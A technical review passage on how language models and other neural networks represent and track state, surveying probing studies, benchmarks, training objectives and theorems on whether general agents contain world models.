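A model that tracks changes needs some procedure for updating the state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for that procedure in small models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, training them to predict the correct arrangement after each one. Many other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into rearrangements of five objects.

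Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, and then repeats both swaps. The four swaps give BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB in turn.

The team found no sign that models handle one move per layer. Some appear to use an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring moves. The first two swaps together send the first cup to the end of the row, and so do the last two. The next layer combines these results. Sending the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves (2⁷ is 128), while handling one move per layer would take 100 layers.

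Partway through this computation, the model holds the combined effect of the last two swaps, which is not the arrangement of the cups at any moment. A probe for the arrangement would therefore do badly in the early layers even though the model is working correctly.

As a shortcut, other models first work out parity, meaning whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Four swaps can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. With five objects, it narrows 120 orders to 60. The model then uses a version of the associative algorithm to find the right order among those that remain.

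The evidence comes from probes and interventions. In the parity models, a linear probe could read parity in fairly early layers. In the associative models, it could do so only at the last layer, or not at all. Li, Guo and Andreas also changed the first move in a sequence and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence, layer by layer. In the associative models, the number of early tokens whose activations no longer mattered grew exponentially with depth, as the doubling predicts. In the parity models, restoring some activations brought back information about the original arrangement but not its parity. The two algorithms would produce these patterns, though the researchers note that the patterns don't prove that the models follow the algorithms exactly.

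Models of the same design sometimes learned different methods when only the order of their training data differed. These trained models illustrate a premise of the original argument, that networks with different internal organisation can give the same outputs. The methods gave different results on longer sequences, where the associative models generally did better. Over a range of lengths, the parity models still tracked parity reliably but not the full arrangement, so they reliably tracked only a coarsened state.

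Earlier training affected which method a model learned, while model size made little difference. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they had not. Pretrained models learned the parity method instead if they were first trained to predict parity. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method to follow events in ordinary language.

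### Stories, variables and very long histories

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of mechanisms in pretrained models mostly used fixed facts, such as an apple being in Box 1, rather than changes to those facts.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests whether a model carries the current state forward or goes back to the text each time. The experiment replaces the model's internal state at a boundary in the text with the state from another run. In a counting task, the model should continue from the other run's count if it carries its count forward, and from the count given in the text if it rereads the text. The paper reports that the other run's count carries forward, and that the same kind of replacement also transfers the locations of objects after a series of swaps. The object test used the open model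 Gemma 4 26B, with three to five objects and no reasoning before the answer.

Tracking objects through a short story is no longer hard for language models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested older open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters on where objects are in a story. The ability emerged in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and model performance exceeded that of humans.

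Very long histories are still hard, even for recent commercial models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has between 8 and 64,000 updates to a set of variables and asks for their final values. It has four kinds of update:

| Kind of update | Example | What the final value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | let x = 4 | The value given at the start |
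| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | The latest assignment to x |
| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | The last fixed value and every increment since |
| Swapping | x and y trade values | The chain of swaps that brought the value to x |

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on fixed values and overwriting, but they fell to chance on self-reference and swapping once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

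A model can solve the two easier kinds without maintaining a state. It can search the text for the latest assignment to x and copy the value, much as an induction circuit copies a neighbour on the word grid. The harder kinds are a better test because one missed update can change the answer. But the results don't show whether a model failed to represent the state or lost it gradually through small errors, and the benchmark did not include an analysis of these models' internals.

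Architecture is part of the difficulty. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can follow swaps among five objects over sequences of any length in a single pass. In the benchmark's training runs, transformers with 275 million parameters did not fully learn swapping even at the sequence lengths they were trained on. Networks with a recurrent memory did, and some versions kept working on sequences up to about ten times as long. Li, Guo and Andreas had more success with transformers, perhaps because their training gave the correct arrangement after every move.

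Smaller pretrained models also did much better when the same underlying updates were described in some formats than in others. Text about spreadsheet cells was especially hard for them. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model can't track state in general.

### Writing out a chessboard

A researcher can ask the model to write down the state instead of probing for it. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 real chess games and asked for the resulting board in standard notation.

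Counting correct squares can be misleading. A board that lacks only a king has more than 98% of its squares right, but it is not a possible chess position. Harang and colleagues instead generated random sequences of four moves that were legal on the board GPT-4o had written, and checked how many were also legal on the real board. The share fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest.

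Scoring four-move sequences makes the error rate look higher than it is for a single move. If each move had the same chance p of being legal, the score would be p⁴, so a score of 0.6 corresponds to about 88% per move and 0.015 to about 35%, which is still a steep decline. Harang and colleagues also say that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one. This is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.015, unless most of the disagreement appears only after the first move or they mean moves that GPT-4o itself proposed.

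The test measured what GPT-4o could write on request, which may be less than it represented. The researchers acknowledge that a formatting mistake can look like a tracking failure, and that a different prompt, such as one asking for intermediate steps, could change the scores. Newer models have also long since replaced GPT-4o, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

### The part of a model's state it can put into words

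A large model may also encode a fact in a form that serves only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They looked for the part of a model's activations that is ready to be put into words. For each layer ℓ they computed

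J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

which measures how a small change at that layer affects the final layer at the same token or later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Combined with the model's output weights, this gives a direction for each word in its vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word now or later. The team calls the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for the J-space.

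The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it had a large effect on reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer to 6. Over 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

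They also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the unspoken fact without using the J-space, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger part outside did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the new fact from re-entering the J-space.

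Another experiment shows one model using the same fact in two ways. After the model read a Spanish passage, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Line length gives a similar result. When the model only had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number appeared in the J-space. When it was asked for the number of characters, the number did appear there, and swapping it changed the answer.

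Lepori and colleagues' distinction between deployable and inert representations fits these results well. The line length outside the J-space is not inert, because the model uses it to break lines. The model can also make it available for another task when a question requires it. So the 10% figure doesn't mean the other 90% of what a model encodes is useless or permanently out of reach. Variation in activations also doesn't measure how many facts they contain. The method finds only concepts that match a single token, so the true share available for flexible use could be larger.

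The J-space seems to have limited room. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any point. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after it had read the first few, including words that had not come up yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which is a coarse record of the list because it does not show which animals have appeared. The model can still look back at the text for the exact words.

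Newer models have replaced these Claude models, which are still much more capable than the networks in most probing studies. The results are therefore some of the best evidence on how general-purpose models use what they encode.

### State kept in writing

A model that writes down intermediate results has less need to hold them internally. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 then did much worse on school maths problems when it had to answer at once, but its performance fell considerably less when it could write out its steps. With written reasoning, a model also no longer has to carry a long chain of updates through a fixed number of layers.

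An agent, a model that takes a series of actions, usually keeps its state in writing by default, because its prompt includes everything it has seen and done. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced that history with short notes. After each action, a small program updates them:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

Here s is the notes, o is the latest observation, and a is the previous action. The agent sees only the task and the notes. A search procedure looks for programs that keep the notes short without reducing the agent's success rate.

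The notes cut the agent's input by up to 71% in a text-based environment with household tasks and by up to 57% in one with science tasks. The agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the notes than with the full history, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This requirement is even weaker than preserving the best action, because the agent may act differently as long as it succeeds equally often. The result shows directly that a coarse state can be enough for good performance. But the search tuned the notes to particular families of tasks, so they could leave out something a new task needs. Researchers can read the notes and the program that writes them, unlike activations, so they can check what is missing.

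A model won't necessarily use the state, even when it is written out in full. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models tasks that took 16 steps of sorting, filtering and otherwise processing tables. At each step, the prompt listed all the tables so far and two possible actions. A full view showed the contents of every table, while a compact view showed only the contents needed for the correct next action.

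The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed all 50 test tasks in the compact view after fine-tuning on that view, but none in the full view. This happened in all three training runs, even though the full view contained everything in the compact view and more. The compact view hints at which table matters, but when Nie and colleagues gave a related model that hint in both views, it still did worse with the full one. The same pattern appeared in another set of tasks where what was hidden did not depend on the right answer.

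The problem was smaller for a larger and newer model. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B completed 16 of 20 tasks in the full view and all 20 in the compact view. In the science environment, fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter model on a compact view improved its choice of actions in both views. A model trained on a reduced state therefore does not always come to depend on it.

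## Why next-token training can leave states coarse, and what other objectives change

When an agent keeps its state in notes, a person or a search program decides what the notes contain, but the state a network keeps in its activations depends on its training. Next-token training requires little information about the state at any one step. On the five-position line, for example, telling positions 2, 3 and 4 apart helps only with later predictions.

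Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, argue that those later outputs still require the full state. If two histories lead to different futures, they will eventually require different next-token forecasts, so a network with the lowest possible loss must keep them distinct somewhere. It needs a belief state, a summary of the history that is enough to forecast the whole future, which for the walker is its position.

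They tested this on a stream of bits in groups of three. The first two bits are fair coin tosses, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is 50–50 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. A reader who joins midway also has to work out where the groups begin, so there are 36 belief states, many with the same forecast for the next bit.

A small transformer trained on this stream represented such belief states differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-bit forecasts. Some of that match comes from the method, because the team had first fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states. But no map could have separated histories that the network had merged completely. The team found the full belief state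 only by combining activations from all the layers.

### What the last layer has to hold

Through attention, a later token can use an earlier token's activations from every layer except the last layer's output, which is used only for the prediction made at that earlier token. Errors in later predictions can therefore improve what the lower layers store, but they give the last layer's output at the earlier token no training signal. In a simple recurrent network, the same hidden state feeds the current prediction and all later ones, so later errors can improve it too.

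*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) measured the effect in a 12-layer transformer. A linear probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12, so the last two layers lost much of that information. In a network with separate streams for state and prediction, the state stream still held it in the top layer, with a probe loss of 2.03.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a network can predict every next token perfectly even if its final activations are not a belief state. On the line, for example, the final activations could record only "left end", "middle" or "right end". Training the network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't guarantee a belief state either. Suppose the next two coin tosses always match after one history and always differ after another. Each toss on its own is 50–50 in both cases, so a network that predicts them separately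 can treat the two histories alike. These proofs show that a coarse state is possible, but not how often training produces one.

The gap matters for transfer because a new output layer reads the last layer's output. A network could hold the full state in its middle layers and still pass only a coarse version to the new output layer, unless fine-tuning also changes the layers in between.

### A light switch and a shortcut

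A transformer can also get the state right at every step without updating it from one step to the next. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, using automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. One of the simplest is a light with a single button, where the inputs are "press" and "wait" and the state is on or off.

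A recurrent network can track whether the light is on by storing one bit and flipping it at each press. A transformer can do this in a single layer, by using attention to add up the presses and then converting the total to odd or even. After "press, wait, press, press", the total is 3, which is odd, so the light is on. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than there are steps a shortcut. They prove that a transformer can follow any such machine for T steps with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough.

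The conversion is the weak point because the network has to learn separately which totals are odd. When each of 100 inputs has a 50% chance of being a press, the total exceeds 65 in about one sequence in a thousand. When the chance is 90%, the total will be around 90. Accuracy did fall as the share of presses moved away from one half, and it fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

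Ordinary tests would have missed this. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every machine, the best of 20 runs scored above 99%. One machine was a walker on a line who stays put when a move would take them past either end. A two-layer network can track the walker by finding the last moment when the walker must have been at an end and adding up the moves since then. Some attention heads in the trained networks detected those moments.

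A shortcut of this kind keeps more information than the state, so it isn't coarse. Two presses and four presses both leave the light off but give different totals. If fine-tuning relies on the total, the network will treat two routes to the same state differently. That could explain the transformer's low R-IB on the line, which merging states could not. A transformer can easily count the moves right and the moves left, and it can come to rely on either count in a new task.

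Recurrence helps with this, but it isn't the only factor. The LSTM did best on the line task, yet on Othello the pretrained transformer had the highest R-IB of the five networks. The taxi network tracks the current position, though its design doesn't require it to. Giving a model room to store a state is not enough either. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) added a latent memory to a transformer for tracking small mazes, but on 4×4 mazes with keys the version with memory had an accuracy of 0.886, compared with 0.951 for the plain version.

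Liu and colleagues changed a transformer's training so that it wrote out each state before computing the next and its attention favoured recent tokens. Its accuracy then stayed perfect on unusual totals and longer sequences.

### When the simplest solution is the true state

Many solutions fit the same training data, so what a network learns also depends on which one it tends to find. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) analyse an idealised learner that always finds the simplest one. Hidden bits z, each +1 or −1, generate the data x, which are also bits. Any function of such bits is a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of bits in any one product. The complexity of a solution that works in stages is the sum of the stages' degrees.

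Suppose there are two hidden switches, z₁ and z₂, each either +1 or −1. The data contain the first switch, x₁ = z₁, and whether the two match, x₂ = z₁z₂. The second switch is then z₂ = x₁x₂, a degree-2 polynomial in the observed variables.

- Answering one question about the second switch directly from the data costs 2. Working out both switches first costs 1 + 2 = 3, and reading off the answer costs 1 more, for a total of 4.
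- With four different tasks that each cost 2 from the data and 1 from the switches, the direct solutions cost 8 in total. Working out the switches once and reusing them costs 3 + 4 = 7.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task the direct solution never takes more resources than a shared representation. With d hidden bits, the shared representation is certain to be better once its total saving across the tasks exceeds d², though a smaller saving can be enough, as in the two-switch example. With ten hidden bits and a saving of 1 per task, 101 tasks are always enough.

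This does not yet favour the true hidden bits over a scrambled code for them. A task that asks whether the switches match has complexity 1 when computed from the data and 2 when computed from the switches, so recovering the switches makes it harder. Averaged over all possible tasks, no representation that keeps the states distinct has an advantage over another. The random labels in the Othello probe are close to this case. The true bits have an advantage only if tasks that are simple in terms of them are more common than they would be by chance. If so, and if the number of tasks is unlimited, the representation that makes the tasks simplest on average is the hidden bits themselves, though their order and signs may differ.

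Zhang and colleagues regard next-token prediction as many tasks at once. On that view, varied data should favour the true state, which fits the contrast between the taxi networks trained on random walks and on shortest paths. But the theory assumes that each hidden state produces exactly one input, while in Othello many orders of moves lead to the same board. So it can't explain when a network learns to treat two routes as one state, which is where the dispute over transfer is sharpest. The result also depends on architecture, because a scrambled code can be simpler for a network whose building blocks suit the tasks badly.

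### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues add a training target that bears directly on the last layer. Let h_t be the network's final activations after token x_t. A small helper network f takes h_t and the next token and predicts the next activations, ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1}). In its one-step form, the loss is

L = −log p(x_{t+1} | h_t) + λ₁ SmoothL1(h_{t+1}, ĥ_{t+1}) + λ₂ KL( p(· | h_{t+1}) ‖ p(· | ĥ_{t+1}) )

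averaged over tokens. The first term is ordinary next-token training. The second is the distance between the predicted and actual activations, and the third is the difference between the token forecasts that they give. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the additions count. Training treats h_{t+1} as a fixed target, because otherwise the network could make the prediction easy by making all its internal states alike. After training, the transformer works without f.

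On the line, the second term penalises merging the middle positions. If the final activations recorded only "middle", f could not predict what follows a "right", which leads to the right end from 4 but not from 2 or 3. Similarly, a "left" leads to the left end from 2 but not from 3 or 4, so the activations have to distinguish all three positions. Teoh and colleagues prove in general that if the network meets both the next-token and next-state targets perfectly, h_t is a belief state.

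The theorem rules out merging, but it doesn't guarantee a compact state. Activations that stored the entire history would also meet both targets, since f could append the new token. Two routes to the same position could then still have different activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether the states become compact in practice.

The new loss produced large gains in several experiments. In Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, it raised accuracy to 54.8%, from 33.1% with next-token training. In another task, the network has to write the path from the centre of a graph to the end of a given arm. In training it always sees the correct path so far, so after the first step it only has to follow the arm, and training does little to teach it which arm to choose. Networks trained on next-token prediction mostly guess the arm, while the new loss brought accuracy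 close to 100% on all three graph sizes.

Comparisons with other objectives make it less clear how much the belief state helps. On Countdown, the new method with eight-step predictions scored 58.7%, while a network trained to predict eight tokens ahead, without the belief-state guarantee, scored 57.3%. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on eight benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token training, 58.8% with one-step state prediction and 59.2% with two-step. State prediction also made next-token predictions on held-out text slightly worse.

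The best evidence for a consistent update rule comes from the helper network, f. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to follow 12 rearrangements of five objects, then tested it on 36. The transformer failed beyond 12, even with the new loss. But f, started from the transformer's first activations and run on its own, stayed above 95% accuracy on all 36. The reusable rule was therefore in f, which the transformer doesn't use after training.

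### Better streets, similar detours

Beckmann and colleagues used the taxi data to examine what the new loss changes. They compared two networks from Teoh and colleagues with the same architecture and the same amount of training on random walks. The first three rows below are from Teoh and colleagues, and the rest are from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Next-token training | With next-state prediction |
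|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of points | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Success with 75% random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the final activations | 160 | 53 |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections where teleporting works more than half the time | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Steps at which a wrong intersection has the strongest signal | 0.56% | 0.24% |
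| Such slips corrected within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| Success with 75% least-likely detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The final activations became more compact. The network also represented the streets much better, as expected from training it to predict where each move leads. But success on the harder detours, which force the network to take the legal turn it ranks lowest, rose by only one percentage point. That difference could easily be due to chance unless the test covered more than 10,000 rides.

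The two detour results need not conflict, because random turns are easier to handle. On random turns, the network trained to predict eight tokens ahead also reached 95%, so the gain doesn't depend on predicting internal states.

The network's record of the streets probably did not limit it on the harder detours. Long detours weaken its signal for the taxi's current position, and a better record of where each street leads helps little when that position is wrong. The new loss made these position errors less than half as common but harder to recover from. Teleporting worked about equally well in both networks, so there is no sign that the one trained with the new loss relied more on its position code.

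### Rubik's Cubes with the state as a target

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* supplies the true state as a training target, whereas next-state prediction doesn't specify what the internal state should be. Its networks solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes by predicting the next move of a shortest solution from the scrambled cube's colours and the moves so far. The input never includes the colours after each move.

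Some networks learned only from solutions. Others first learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence, and then learned from solutions. A third group learned both at once, using the same solutions as the first group.

Both groups with state training did better in the probing and editing tests described earlier. In the edits, the substituted cube was always as far from solved as the real one and shared no good next move with it.

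All the networks then went through reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at each cube and rewards those that solve it. A solution counts if it is at most three moves longer than the shortest. These are the results for the larger cube:

| Training | First half of the data | Both halves | First half, then reinforcement learning on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
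| State first, then solutions | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| State and solutions together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Reinforcement learning added 2.2 percentage points without state training and about 4 with it. The networks in the last row saw the same cubes as the networks in the first row, so extra cubes can't explain their advantage, but they did get extra information about each cube.

To test whether networks with better state representations gain more from reinforcement learning, the researchers trained 41 more networks per cube. They varied the amount of state training but kept the same short training on solutions and reinforcement learning. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 on the small cube and 0.35 on the large one. Excluding the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84.

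On the small cube, the network with no state training had an accuracy of about 0.01% both before and after reinforcement learning, while the network with the most state training improved from 12.9% to 37.7%. A network that solves almost no cubes receives almost no reward during reinforcement learning, so the gain may depend on its starting accuracy as much as on how well it represents the state.

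On the large cube, by contrast, the gain was 6.4 points with no state training, 6.1 with the most, and roughly 4 to 6 in between. The correlation of 0.84 therefore describes differences of about two points, after leaving out networks that gained more than most. Probe accuracy predicted final accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Do better states cause better transfer?

In the cube and taxi experiments, the researchers varied the training objective between otherwise matched networks, so differences between the networks are evidence of the objective's effects. It is harder to show that performance improved because the networks represented state better. State training could also help in other ways, such as by teaching a network to combine long series of moves, and probe accuracy would rise along with performance either way.

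Edits give better evidence of whether state affects performance, because they change the state without changing the training. The cube edits changed the chosen move, and a stronger position signal helped the larger taxi network handle detours. So for these tasks, a better state causes better performance, at least in part. But the benefit depends on what the network lacks. When state training and solutions had to share a fixed amount of data in the cube experiments, accuracy after the longest training was highest when about an eighth of the data went to state training. Accuracy fell as that share grew and left fewer solutions to learn from.

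There is less evidence about transfer. The cube study shows that state training carries over to one new task, solving cubes, which was chosen because it needs that state. The network had previously only predicted colours after random moves. The taxi tests put a network in unfamiliar situations but keep its original task. Neither study fine-tuned a network on many unrelated functions of the state, as the inductive bias probe does, so it is unclear whether these objectives would raise the low R-IB scores that began the dispute.

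## Must a system that succeeds at many new tasks model its environment?

Most of the experiments so far start with a trained network and look for the states it keeps. A 2025 theorem instead starts with success at a very wide range of tasks and derives a model of the environment from it. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the view that a system can transfer well with only a crude picture of the world.

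### What the theorem assumes

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state in full, and its policy (the rule by which it acts) gives exactly one action for each history and goal.

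In the simplest goals, the agent must be in a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step, or eventually. These goals can be combined into sequences, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

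Richens and colleagues require the agent to be competent at every goal up to some depth n, meaning that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's, where δ is the agent's failure rate. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

They prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

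|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a true probability of one half, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent at depth 201. The same bound holds at depth 2,001 for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9). For an outcome with a true probability of 0.001, however, the permitted error for the perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible.

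### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof contains a procedure for finding P. An example environment has two states, a closed door and an open one. Pushing the closed door opens it with probability 0.7. Pulling the open door always closes it, and the other moves do nothing.

A researcher who doesn't know the 0.7 sets a goal with two alternatives:

- Push once to begin, then make ten attempts to push the closed door open, of which at most k succeed.
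- Pull once to begin, then make ten such attempts, of which more than k succeed.

The opening move only commits the agent to one of the alternatives, so it shows which one the agent is pursuing. It does not count as one of the ten attempts.

| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Pull |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Pull |
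| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Push |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Push |

The researcher raises k until the agent switches from pulling to pushing. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. More attempts would bring the estimate closer to 0.7. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its outcome, so ten attempts plus the opening move make a goal of depth 21.

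An agent with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point. If it pushed at k = 6, its chance of success would be at most 0.350, but it needs at least 0.520, which is 80% of 0.650. With δ = 0.5, either opening is good enough at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals for the next step, its choices can't be used to bound the transition probabilities, even if those choices are perfect. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, if the goal is to have a door open at the next step and pushing is the action most likely to open it, the agent pushes whether that works 1% or 99% of the time.

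This doesn't carry over directly to next-token predictors, which output probabilities instead of choices. If the door has a 0.7 chance of opening, a good predictor outputs 0.7.

The taxi networks are closer to the theorem's agents, because each receives a destination and chooses turns. But "eventually reach this corner" is a goal of depth 1, and at that depth the theorem's error bound is too loose to rule anything out. So the shortest-path network's good routes and poor map don't contradict the theorem.

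### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. With N attempts, the error is at most

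√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

The bound is about 0.07 for P = 0.5, a perfect agent and 100 attempts, compared with 0.05 for an agent that does not randomise. It grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The researcher can ask a perfect agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the door, the agent prefers three successes in a row (probability 0.343) to a single failure (0.3), but prefers a single failure to four successes in a row (0.240). The first choice implies P³ ≥ 1 − P and the second implies P⁴ ≤ 1 − P, so P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

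The second extension, to environments that the agent sees only in part, seems relevant to the dispute about transfer because Othello networks have to work out a hidden board from a list of moves. But in Cifuentes's proof the goals still refer to the true states, and the agent can reach them by moving at random, so only its first move requires knowledge. For example, the agent will sooner or later push the door while it is closed, and the push will work 70% of the time whether or not the agent can see the door.

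A blind agent that knew the number 0.7 could therefore meet the theorem's standard without tracking whether the door was open. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities.

### A model in the answers

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The door agent does not have to store the number 0.7, because the researcher could get the same estimate from a table listing the right opening move for each k.

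The extraction is also very different from the simple function of a network's activations that M. Li and colleagues require of a world model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Finding each to within 0.05 takes about seven questions if every answer halves the range of possible switching points, or about 14,000 questions in all. Each question is also very large, because even with ten attempts its two alternatives together cover all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure.

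A defender can reply that no realistic agent could store a table for so many goals, so it would have to compress the answers, and a model of the environment is a good way to do that. This argument is plausible, but it is about what networks learn and is not part of the proof.

Richens and colleagues tested agents in an environment of that size after 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. The average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents at depth 10 to 0.031 for the most experienced at depth 600. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with explicit models that they had built from their experience, so the experiment can't show that an agent without such a model would acquire one.

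### Long itineraries on a coarse map

The theorem's guarantee depends on the variety of its goals as well as their depth. Suppose all the goals on the five-position line are itineraries of the form "reach the right end, then the left end, then the middle", with no deadlines. An agent that can distinguish only the left end, the right end and the middle (positions 2, 3 and 4 treated as one state) can complete any of them, however long. It keeps going right until it reaches the right end, then left until it reaches the left end, so its failure rate is zero at every depth.

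This example is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to systems that are also competent at goals such as "reach 3, then be at 4 at the next step". But it shows that a system can succeed at any number of tasks that depend only on a coarsened state without representing anything finer than that state.

The proof uses only about n goals for each transition, but these are built to isolate that transition, unlike ordinary transfer tasks. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiments, each of the three disc-counting tasks also had its own fine-tuned copy of the network, so there was no single policy to which the proof could apply. A language model that follows arbitrary instructions fits the theorem better, but a high benchmark score doesn't show that its failure rate is bounded on every goal up to a given depth.

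### Agents that are competent only in places

It may be unrealistic to expect any agent to keep meeting that standard as goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Such an agent cannot follow the route to ever more accurate models that Richens and colleagues describe, in which the failure rate stays fixed while the depth grows. The proof does not cover agents that remember their progress through a sequence of sub-goals.

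Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, its estimate for that transition must be accurate, even if its other estimates are wrong. They also show how to take goals on which the agent does badly and construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour would look competent. Behaviour alone therefore can't show what the agent gets right in those cases.

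One experiment used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door placed at transitions that passed the test and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agents fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper. Success at the first task would have been a poor predictor of success at the second. The test can be used only when someone knows or can estimate the true probability, because it checks the agent's choices against that probability.

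### What value estimates add

Some agents contain more information than their choices reveal. A value-based agent estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, by Letcher, Fellows and colleagues including Richens (2026), examines when those estimates are enough to infer how the environment works.

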